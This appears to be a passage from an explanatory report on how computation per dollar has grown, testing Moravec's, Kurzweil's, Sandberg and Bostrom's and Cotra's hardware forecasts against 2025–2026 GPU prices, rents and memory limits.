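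GPU computation per dollar clearly outpaced the long-run trend only twice, around 2017 with matrix units and after mid-2024 with the Blackwell generation. Over the whole history of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, even FP16 computation per dollar with matrix units grew by an average of 41% a year, compared with 35% for the trend since 1940. That difference compounds to a factor of only 1.6 over a decade.

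### Memory bandwidth and the Inference Performance Index

Arithmetic has become cheaper much faster than the memory that supplies it with data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of GPU memory doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. Because chip prices also rose, size and bandwidth per dollar grew only about 7% a year, doubling roughly every ten years.

Memory bandwidth per dollar has also grown more slowly than arithmetic per dollar on Nvidia's leading chips. A thousand dollars bought about 126 gigabytes per second of bandwidth on the P100, 100 on the H100 and 190 on the B300. Between the P100 and the H100, FP16 arithmetic per dollar grew almost ninefold, while bandwidth per dollar fell by a fifth.

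This is less of a problem for training than for generating text, because training uses large matrix multiplications that use each number many times. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads every weight the model needs from memory and uses each in a single multiply-add. If the chip handles many users' requests together, it can read the weights once for all of them, but it then also has to keep a record of each user's earlier text in memory. These records grow especially large for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps.

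A simplified example shows why more memory can help so much. Suppose a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes and each request needs another 10. Eight linked H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves room for 14 requests, or fewer than two per chip. Seventy-two linked GB300s have about 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 2,000 requests, or 28 per chip. Each chip has 3.6 times as much memory but can handle 16 times as many requests, because the larger group spreads one copy of the weights over many more chips.

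In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index meant to capture such effects. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory, chip-to-chip links and FLOP/s. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the index gives the GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. At $42,000 for a GB300 and $26,000 for an H100, that is a 15-fold gain per dollar, compared with 1.5-fold when measured by 8-bit FLOP/s.

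The 15-fold figure is somewhat high because the chip prices exclude the network that connects 72 GB300s. The closely related B300, used in groups of eight, has a little over half the capacity per chip. At the same chip price, its gain over the H100 would still be about eightfold per dollar. NVIDIA reports an even larger difference on AgentPerf, a test of how many agents a system can serve at once, with 57.5 agents per GPU on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200. NVIDIA chose to publish that result, but it agrees in direction with Epoch AI's model.

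The gap also appears in the world's total stock of chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Inference has no single cost, however, because the cost depends on how fast each user wants a reply. Nexithon Technologies quotes results in which a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs produced 48,929 tokens per second when serving 1,536 requests at once (about 32 per user), and 804 tokens per second when serving five (about 161 per user). Cost also depends on the rest of the system. In another test, adding shared storage for the records of earlier text let the same eight B300s produce 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour.

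FLOP/s per dollar remains the better of the two measures for forecasting training compute. It is less reliable for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results, because generating those attempts is inference.

### Rental prices in 2026

Chip rental prices can rise while the hardware stays the same. According to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At 40% utilisation in FP16, a dollar bought about 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the first price and 6.1 × 10¹⁷ at the second, a fall of 28% in five months. At the usual doubling time of 2.5 years, improvements in hardware price-performance take about 14 months to offset that fall.

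Demand was the main cause. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* links the rise to the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools and of open models, and to newly funded AI companies looking for chips. It adds that the same demand raised other prices in the supply chain, including DRAM and NAND memory prices. AI accelerators contain large amounts of DRAM, so higher memory prices also make new accelerators more expensive to build. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

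Prices had not come back down by the autumn. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* found several providers raising their list prices in October 2026, after cuts in 2025, and gives Amazon's on-demand rate as $6.88 an hour. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, puts on-demand rates at about $2 to $12, a sixfold range for the same four-year-old chip, with one estimate of the median near $3.39. These rates require no long commitment, so they aren't comparable with the one-year contracts.

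Rents have also fallen sharply. AI Impacts recorded that the price of renting one of Amazon's CPU machines, paid three years in advance, fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017. Computation per dollar on that machine nearly doubled in two and a half years with no change in the hardware. A series based on launch prices would not show this gain, or the losses that H100 renters suffered in 2026.

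## Moravec's and Kurzweil's projections of computing per thousand dollars

In the late 1990s, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil forecast when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected this in the 2020s. Kurzweil, an inventor and author, expected it around 2020 and later around 2023. Both specified how much computing power $1,000 would buy, so their projections can be compared with the chips on sale in 2025 regardless of how much a brain really needs. Moravec's figure was roughly right for graphics cards and much too high for CPUs, while Kurzweil's was much too high for both.

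### Moravec's estimate

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) measured computing speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, which is equivalent to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its speed at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

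The price of $1,000 came from an economic argument. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. Moravec expected their successors to reach 100 million MIPS within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use such an expensive machine to do what a person could do. He therefore asked when a machine that fast would cost about $1,000.

Moravec plotted the speed per $1,000 of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Speed per $1,000 rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of a book on robots, puts the doubling time of computer power at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by 1997. The plot's caption in Moravec's *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998) credits a computer architecture class at New York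 University with the data for 1987 to 1994, which cover some of the steepest part of the plot.

The date depends heavily on which of these rates continues. Personal computers in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so they needed to become about a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings.

| Doubling time | Period with that rate | Year that 100 MIPS becomes 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Late 1990s, according to Moravec | 2017 |
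| 1.2 years | Personal computers, from 10 MIPS in 1993 to 100 in 1997 | 2021 |
| 1.5 years | 1980s | 2027 |
| 2 years | 1950s to 1970s | 2037 |

Personal computers cost more than $1,000 in 1997, which adds a year or two to most of these dates. Moravec predicted that 100 million MIPS would arrive "in home computers before 2030". Growth could slow from its late-1990s rate and still meet this prediction, but a two-year doubling time would be too slow.

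Moravec also knew that cheaper computation doesn't guarantee that researchers will use more of it. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. This was because researchers had moved from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s.

### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

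In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil started from neural network chips that cost $2,000 in 1997 and performed about 2 billion calculations per second. He assumed that this speed would double every year, reaching about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020. He expected an ordinary personal computer to reach that speed five years later, because its general-purpose design is less suited to such simple, repetitive calculations. Kurzweil therefore foresaw that specialised chips would outperform CPUs, and the five-year lead he gave them amounts to a factor of 32 at one doubling a year.

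*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. Its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), fits a formula to twentieth-century machines, where *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.13 years |
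| 2010 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.07 years |
| 2015 | 3 × 10¹³ | 1.00 years |
| 2020 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.94 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.91 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.89 years |

Kurzweil had a theoretical reason to expect acceleration. Let *V* be computation per unit of cost and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to *V*, because better computers help them design the next ones. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then adds the resources that people devote to computation, *N*, which also grow exponentially:

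*V* = *aW*, *N* = *c*e^(*kt*), d*W*/d*t* = *bNV* = *abc*e^(*kt*)*W*

The growth rate of knowledge is now *abc*e^(*kt*), which rises at the same rate as spending. Knowledge therefore follows a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially.

The fitted curve gives this theory little support. In the formula, the growth rate rises by only 1.2% a year. If the theory were right, spending on computation would also have risen by only 1.2% a year, more slowly than the world economy. But by Kurzweil's own estimate, the computer industry grew from almost nothing to about a trillion dollars a year. The long-run series that Epoch AI takes from AI Impacts shows no acceleration, with a doubling time of 2.3 years since 1940.

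The sources for Kurzweil's chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, include Moravec's table of processors and one of his earlier books, so Kurzweil's curve does not independently support Moravec's.

### The argument that growth outlives each chip technology

Both forecasters expected computation per dollar to keep growing after engineers could no longer shrink transistors. Kurzweil told Edge that Moore's law was the fifth technology to produce exponential growth in computing, after others such as relays and vacuum tubes. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since he was a student in the 1960s and would do so again within 25 years. That would require it to double every ten months.

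Moravec pointed out that earlier warnings about the limits of shrinking chips had proved wrong. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, experienced engineers warned that chips would overheat, need too many external connections and suffer from interference between neighbouring wires. Chip makers solved these problems with methods that laboratories had already developed, and progress sped up. Moravec expected the same outcome when similar warnings appeared in 1996, at 0.1 micrometres. He listed possible successors to the ordinary transistor, including single-electron transistors, single-molecule switches and quantum computers.

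None of these successors has replaced the silicon transistor in commercial processors. After CPU clock rates stalled, most of the gain for neural networks came from building chips with many simple silicon arithmetic units, then adding matrix units and shorter number formats. The optimists were right that engineers would find another way to keep improving chips, but mostly wrong about which one. Designers can't repeat some of these changes, which matters when extrapolating the trend.

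*The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), by an investor at Future Ventures, treats the changes in hardware as further cases of one technology taking over from another. In its version of Kurzweil's chart, Nvidia's GPUs take the lead from Intel's CPUs about 15 years before publication, and chips designed only for AI then take it from the GPUs. It recommends that businesses plan on the trend lasting another 20 years.

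This chart has two problems as a forecasting tool. It shows only the machines with the best price-performance, which leaves out everything Intel made in those 15 years. Someone extending the line in 2005 would have needed to know that GPUs would take over, because CPUs fell far below it. The vertical scale also makes errors look small. Each tick is a factor of 100, so a forecast that was a hundred times too high would miss by a single tick.

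*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, relies on a single new point on Kurzweil's chart, AMD's $270 RX 7600 graphics card, which performs 21.4 trillion FLOP/s in FP32.

The post describes the card as on trend and projects that price-performance will improve roughly a thousandfold by 2030. The card offers 7.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, but Kurzweil's formula gives 135 times as much for 2023.

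Commenters on the post objected that transistors can't become smaller than atoms, and that physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Chips are still far from that minimum, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. By Dally's figures, an FP16 multiply-add in a matrix unit used nearly a billion times as much, although each multiply-add erases many bits. The post's author replied that chips could also become cheaper to make without becoming faster. So far, prices of leading AI chips have risen instead, increasing sixfold from the P100 to the H100.

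### Kurzweil's 2024 update

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil extends the chart to 2023 in constant dollars. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, which means it doubled every 16 months, and concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

However, the hardware was about six years behind the 2005 schedule. On Science Friday, a radio programme, Kurzweil gave the latest point as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. His formula reaches that level in 2017 and gives 80 times as much for 2023, or about 50 times as much if it uses 2005 dollars.

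Most of the shortfall comes from slower growth. The formula implies 220,000-fold growth between 2005 and 2023, about 20 times the growth Kurzweil measured. The remaining factor of four was already present in 2005, when the formula gave a higher value than his later data imply, partly because of inflation.

The updated chart also shows much less acceleration than the formula. Kurzweil now describes the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant growth rate. Calculations per second per dollar rose from 0.000007 in 1939 to 135 billion in 2023. The average doubling time over that period is 19 months, only slightly longer than the 16 months since 2005. Under the formula, the doubling time falls to 11 months by 2023.

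Kurzweil's recent points appear to use AI hardware and short number formats. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he described the last point as a Google computer that performs 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. Google's TPU v5e would fit that figure at a price of about $3,000, since its peak is 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A Google machine built from H100s at about $30,000 each would also fit, if counted in FP8 with sparsity. He also mentioned a new Nvidia chip with half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, which matches the B200's FP4 rate with sparsity at a price of about $40,000.

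The book also lists a Google Cloud A3 virtual machine at 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2023. That equals the combined FP16 peak of about 26,000 H100s, so the figure must be for a large cluster.

### What $1,000 bought in 2025

Two consumer products provide a simple test of these projections. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a 16-core CPU, launched in August 2024 at $649. Each core runs at 4.3 gigahertz and can perform 64 FP32 operations per cycle, for a total peak of 16 × 4.3 billion × 64, or about 4.4 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 5070 graphics card launched in March 2025 at $549. Its 6,144 arithmetic units run at 2.51 gigahertz and each perform two operations per cycle, for a total peak of 31 trillion FLOP/s in FP32. Its matrix units reach 494 trillion in FP4, without sparsity.

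The CPU's rate is an estimate that assumes four ordinary instructions per cycle on every core, which is more than most programs achieve. The last row uses Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip priced at $42,000. Moravec's target is 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for 2025.

| Hardware and type of operation | Operations per second per $1,000 | Share of Moravec's target | Kurzweil's 2025 value is higher by | Year Kurzweil's curve reached this level |
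|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 9950X, ordinary instructions | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.4% | 120,000 times | 2008 |
| Ryzen 9 9950X, FP32 | 6.8 × 10¹² | 7% | 7,400 times | 2013 |
| RTX 5070, FP32 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 56% | 900 times | 2016 |
| RTX 5070, FP4 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 900% | 56 times | 2020 |
| B300, FP4 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 320% | 160 times | 2018 |

The GPU comes much closer to both projections than the CPU does. It offers eight times as much peak FP32 arithmetic per dollar, and using FP4 raises that by another factor of 16. The combined gain is a factor of about 130, but Kurzweil's curve is still 56 times too high.

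These are chip prices, while both forecasters had whole computers in mind. A complete machine with an RTX 5070 costs around twice as much as the card. But $1,000 in 1997 was worth about $2,000 in 2025, so the two corrections roughly cancel for Moravec's projection. For Kurzweil's 2005 figure, the inflation correction is a factor of about 1.65, which is not quite enough to offset the cost of the rest of the computer.

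Moravec's projection for memory was much less accurate. He observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so he expected 100 terabytes (100 million megabytes) to go with his 100 million MIPS. The RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes, or 22 gigabytes per $1,000, about 1/4,600 of what he expected. Ordinary computer memory cost about $3 a gigabyte in mid-2025, so even $1,000 of it would have been only about a third of a terabyte.

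### Instructions, calculations and FLOP

The table treats an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP as equal, but they are different units of work. An instruction can add two numbers, fetch one from memory or jump to another part of a program. MIPS ratings are also inconsistent. The list on Surf Wiki mixes results from Dhrystone, a standard speed test, with ratings from other sources.

Moravec used MIPS to measure equivalent work. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, although its general-purpose processors ran at only about 1,000 MIPS. By the same reasoning, a GPU's rating should count the instructions a CPU would need to do the same matrix arithmetic. A simple CPU program uses about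 four instructions for each multiply-add, to fetch two numbers, multiply them and add the result. A multiply-add counts as two FLOP, so one FLOP is equivalent to about two instructions.

A conversion based on older computers gives nearly the same answer. Grace (2015), using a ratio from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, equated 2.3 million MIPS with about a trillion FLOP/s, or 2.3 instructions per FLOP. At that ratio, Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 4.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which the RTX 5070 exceeds by about 30% per $1,000 in FP32. Nvidia's RTX 4090 had already passed that level in 2022, with 5.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000 at its launch price of $1,600.

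Moravec's graph was more optimistic than the deadline in his text. Grace read it as reaching 2.3 million MIPS per $1,000 in 2015, equivalent to $1 per billion FLOP/s. She put the actual price at $3. Graphics cards were already far cheaper by peak FP32 speed, with the GTX 580 offering a billion FLOP/s for 32 cents in 2010, but they later fell behind the graph on that measure. If the graph kept rising tenfold every four years, it would give about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per $1,000 for 2025, nearly six times the RTX 5070's FP32 figure but only a third of its FP4 figure.

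Moravec became more pessimistic. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* reports that by 2009 he expected to need another 20 to 30 years, apparently because he thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. His original date was more accurate for FP32 graphics cards.

"Calculations" are even harder to define than instructions, because Kurzweil's chart runs from mechanical devices to chips that multiply 8-bit numbers. The units are also easy to mix up, as in the LessWrong post, whose table labels the RTX 4090's 83 trillion FLOP/s as FP8. A commenter pointed out that this is the rate of the card's ordinary units. Its FP8 rate is 661 trillion FLOP/s, or 1,321 trillion with sparsity, so the card's value on the chart can vary 16-fold depending on which rate is used. The range is wider on newer data-centre chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the design used in the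 B300, which Epoch AI lists at 80 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, about 1/170 of its dense FP4 rate.

The choice of unit can determine whether Moravec was right, but Kurzweil's curve is too high even under favorable assumptions. Measuring the RTX 5070's performance in FP4 reduces the shortfall from his curve to a factor of 56, and including sparsity halves it to 28. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 reduces it to 17, and counting each FLOP as 2.3 calculations reduces it to about 7. These figures also exclude the cost of the rest of the computer.

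### Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, published in 2008, about five years after CPU clock rates had stopped rising, fitted separate trends to MIPS per dollar and FLOP/s per dollar. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, doubling every 1.7 years, and FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years, doubling every 2.3 years.

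The next table extends these and the earlier trends from 2008 to 2025. For comparison, it shows the gain from the GTX 280 of 2008, again counted at 620 billion FLOP/s, to the RTX 5070. Neither card's price is adjusted for inflation.

| Projection or measurement | Growth per dollar, 2008 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 formula | 160,000 times |
| Moravec's personal computers, tenfold every four years | 18,000 times |
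| Roadmap, MIPS | 1,100 times |
| Roadmap, FLOP/s | 160 times |
| GTX 280 to RTX 5070, FP32 on both | 59 times |
| GTX 280 in FP32 to RTX 5070 in FP4 | 940 times |

The roadmap's FLOP/s trend was too high by a factor of 2.7 for someone who stayed with FP32 and too low by a factor of 6 for someone who moved to FP4. Both errors are much smaller than Kurzweil's. Averaging over a long period helped Sandberg and Bostrom more than seeing CPU progress stall did, because a few slow years barely change a trend fitted to several decades. Moravec and Kurzweil gave more weight to the 1990s, when CPU speeds were rising unusually fast.

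Even with a good growth rate, a forecast depends on the chip it starts from. Applied to the Core i7-2600K of 2011, at 0.69 billion FLOP/s per dollar, the roadmap's FLOP/s trend gives 45 billion for 2025, only 20% below the RTX 5070's FP32 figure of 56 billion. Applied to the GTX 580 of 2010, it gives almost 300 billion, about five times the RTX 5070's figure. Starting from the CPU gives the better forecast only because two errors nearly cancel. It leaves out the jump from CPUs to graphics cards, but the trend overstates how quickly FP32 arithmetic got cheaper afterwards.

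## The price of computing in Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* in 2020. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, which Cotra pictured as a model able to do almost any job that people can do remotely. For each year up to 2100, her model compares the training compute such an AI would need with the amount a developer could afford. She estimated the first quantity from biological reference points, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the total for all animal brains during evolution. The second is the product of three forecasts:

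affordable compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run × improvement in algorithms

Cotra's best guesses implied about a 46% chance that the required compute would be affordable by 2050. The first factor in this estimate is the hardware forecast, which projects FLOP per dollar of running time.

### The V100 as the starting point

Cotra started from a GPU, not a CPU. According to Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her reference chip was Nvidia's V100, which she assumed a developer could rent for about $1 an hour and run at a third of its peak speed. Using the V100's FP16 peak gives:

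125 trillion FLOP/s × 1/3 × 3,600 seconds per hour ÷ $1 per hour = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

Cotra's figure for 2020 was 10¹⁷, a third lower, probably because she rounded. The calculation comes close to her figure only if it counts the V100's matrix units, since the chip's ordinary FP32 units would give 1.8 × 10¹⁶. Her starting point therefore already included the gains from switching from CPUs to GPUs and from adding matrix units, which a forecast based on CPUs would have missed.

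Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years from 2020, which gives 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. She set a ceiling of 10²⁴, 2.5 million times the 2025 figure. Her curve is logistic, so growth slows as it nears the ceiling, which steady doubling would reach in about 2078. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on hardware and AI forecasts, describes her forecast as about six more factors of ten by 2100, half as many as computing gained between the 1960s and the 2020s.

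### Why Cotra expected a doubling every 2.5 years

AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* reports that computing price-performance had recently improved far more slowly than in the previous quarter century, when it rose tenfold every four years.

Cotra gave weight to both the slow and the fast period. In passages that Hadshar quotes, she argued that the slow growth from 2008 to 2018 was probably more informative than older data, because it likely reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But she thought it wrong to extend one slow decade over a period several times as long, because the earlier, faster growth had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in the type of hardware. A technical adviser also told her that the A100 improved on the V100 enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years instead of about 3.5.

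The A100 was weak evidence of a trend because it was only one new chip. Its peak FP16 performance was 2.5 times that of the V100, released three years earlier. That is a doubling every 2.3 years, ignoring any increase in price.

Cotra also worked out where future gains might come from. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her list, which covers about 20 years.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
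|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Designing chips for deep learning | 6 |
| Chip makers spreading development costs over longer-lived designs | 2 |
| Buyers spreading the purchase price over a longer life | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |
| Product | 144 |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years. Cotra forecast a doubling every 2.5 years, which is a 256-fold gain over the same period, so the list accounts for most but not all of her forecast. She thought unforeseen improvements to silicon chips, or a new technology such as optical computing, could add more.

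Transistors, the part closest to Moore's law, contribute only a factor of 3. The largest contribution is a one-time sixfold gain from specialisation, which Cotra expected within five to ten years. She divided this gain into two parts. Moving data made up about 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU, and keeping memory closer to the arithmetic units could cut the total cost to about a third. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could then double operations per dollar.

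Nvidia soon delivered the 8-bit gain by adding FP8 to the H100, and FP4 has since gone beyond Cotra's list. The communication gain is harder to judge. The H100 performs about twice as many FP16 operations per byte of memory bandwidth as the V100, which is the change she expected, but the B200 does not improve on that ratio.

The three factors of 2, by contrast, depend largely on chip designs changing more slowly, so that companies can spread their costs over more years and more units. That had not happened by 2026. Nvidia was still releasing new data-centre chips almost every year, and its prices had risen. Cotra's list partly protects the forecast against a slowdown in chip progress, since chips that stop getting faster should eventually get cheaper.

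Cotra called these numbers "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the quantitative estimates in her report, and said that she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. She trusted the forecast most for the years up to about 2040.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) multiplies three corrections and concludes that her starting point was almost ten times too low.

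| Assumption in 2020 | Correction | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The V100 as reference chip | The A100, released in late 2020, offered 2 to 3 times as much per dollar | 2.5 |
| Rent of about $1 an hour | Large companies paid 2 to 3 times less | 2.5 |
| Utilisation of one third | Developers had reached about 50% | 1.5 |
| Product | | 9.4 |

This raises the 2020 figure to about 9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and the 2025 forecast to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Cotra left the doubling time at 2.5 years because, as far as she knew, that rate had roughly held.

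The revised starting point is plausible for a company that owned its chips. An A100 running at half its FP16 peak delivers 9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar if it costs $0.60 an hour. At its 2023 price of about $12,000, spread over 3.9 years of continuous use, the chip alone costs $0.35 an hour. That leaves $0.25 an hour for electricity, servers, networking and buildings. The first correction is less certain. It matches the ratio of the two chips' FP16 peaks, so it is right only if an A100 cost no more per hour than a V100.

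A factor of 9.4 equals eight years of hardware progress at Cotra's growth rate. It moves the date of transformative AI by much less, because spending was also growing and algorithms were improving, which would have closed the gap sooner. Cotra moved her median date from 2050 to 2040, but mostly for other reasons. She listed the changes that shortened her forecast roughly in order of importance, and the hardware correction came last. The first was that AI might transform the world after automating only AI research, which would take a less capable system than she had imagined.

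### Both forecasts against 2025 prices

The next table tests the two forecasts. Its figures are new calculations, not published estimates, and apply the FLOP-per-dollar formula with 40% utilisation and dense peak rates. The H100 rent of $2 an hour is a round number. The B200 rent is the price before a 94% increase that the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in June 2026 in *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026). The hourly cost of owned chips again covers only the purchase price, spread over 3.9 years. The purchase prices are $26,000 for the H100, $35,000 for the B200 and $12,000 for Google's TPU v7.

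| Chip and number format | Cost per hour | FLOP per dollar | Multiple of the 2020 forecast (4 × 10¹⁷) | Multiple of the 2022 forecast (3.8 × 10¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, rented, FP16 | $2.00 | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 | 0.19 |
| H100, rented, FP8 | $2.00 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 | 0.38 |
| B200, rented, FP16 | $2.63 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| H100, owned, FP16 | $0.76 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 4.7 | 0.49 |
| H100, owned, FP8 | $0.76 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 9.4 | 0.99 |
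| B200, owned, FP16 | $1.02 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 7.9 | 0.83 |
| B200, owned, FP8 | $1.02 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 16 | 1.7 |
| TPU v7, owned by Google, FP8 | $0.35 | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 47 | 4.9 |

The 2020 forecast of computation per dollar was too low in every case. For someone renting H100s and training in FP16, the error is small, a factor of 1.8. The H100 has eight times the V100's peak FP16 performance and cost twice as much per hour, so performance per dollar rose fourfold in five years, as Cotra predicted. The error comes from her starting figure, which was too low by a factor of 1.5, and from the rise in utilisation from a third to 40%, a factor of 1.2.

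The error is much larger for the companies that train the most expensive models, and those companies matter most to Cotra's question. A developer that owned B200s and trained in FP8 got about 16 times as much computation per dollar as she forecast in 2020. It is fair to count FP8 because she expected a switch to 8-bit numbers.

The 2022 forecast, by contrast, is far too high for renters, by a factor of five for an H100 in FP16, but much more accurate for owners. The chip costs in the table understate the cost of ownership. If electricity, servers, networking and buildings add an illustrative 50%, an owned B200 delivers 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in FP16 and 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in FP8. The 2022 forecast lies between these two figures.

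Two other adjustments would raise the measured values, but neither changes the overall result. Cotra stated her spending forecast in 2020 dollars, and a 2020 dollar was worth about $1.25 in 2025. If her hardware forecast is also in 2020 dollars, every figure in the table should be a quarter higher. Assuming 50% utilisation, as she did in 2022, would add another quarter.

Hadshar was harsher in 2023. Using an estimate from Epoch AI, she judged that both of Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were already inaccurate, and that the 2022 one was certain to prove closer than a rival set of forecasts from a tournament. She could be certain of this only if the estimate for 2023 was already above 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The estimate may be that high because it assumes chips run at peak speed. An H100 bought at its 2023 price of $30,000 would deliver 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over 3.9 years if it always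 ran at its FP16 peak. At 40% utilisation it would deliver 1.6 × 10¹⁸, less than half of Cotra's revised forecast for 2025.

### Rents since 2023

Cotra's forecast is a smooth curve, but GPU rents have moved up and down with demand. The newsletter Latent Space reports that H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour in 2023, and that a later oversupply let customers rent them at close to cost. Rents rose again in 2026. EconoTimes reported a rent of $2.74 an hour in mid-October, from an index of actual transactions, and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers (*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

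At 40% utilisation in FP16, an H100 renter got the following amounts of computation.

| Year | Rent per hour | FLOP per dollar | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.70 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2025 | $2.00 | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2026 | $2.74 | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁸ |

By late 2026, the original forecast was almost exactly right for this kind of customer, and the revised one was ten times too high. The original forecast's accuracy is partly luck, because it depends on a shortage that Cotra's model doesn't include.

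Renting a newer chip might not have bought more computation per dollar. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, which gives 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in FP16, a third less than the H100 at $2.74 an hour. This comparison is less certain than those for the H100 because the B200 price is implied and is almost twice the $5.10 that 中财网 reported in June.

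### Growth from 2020 to 2025

Cotra's growth rate proved more accurate than her starting point. The table compares that rate with several measures of growth in computation per dollar. The second, third and fourth rows hold utilisation constant. The last two rows extend published rates for purchase prices, measured over other periods, to five years.

| Measure | Growth per year | Growth in five years |
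|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 32% | 4.0 times |
| V100 at $1 an hour to H100 at $2, FP16 | 32% | 4.0 times |
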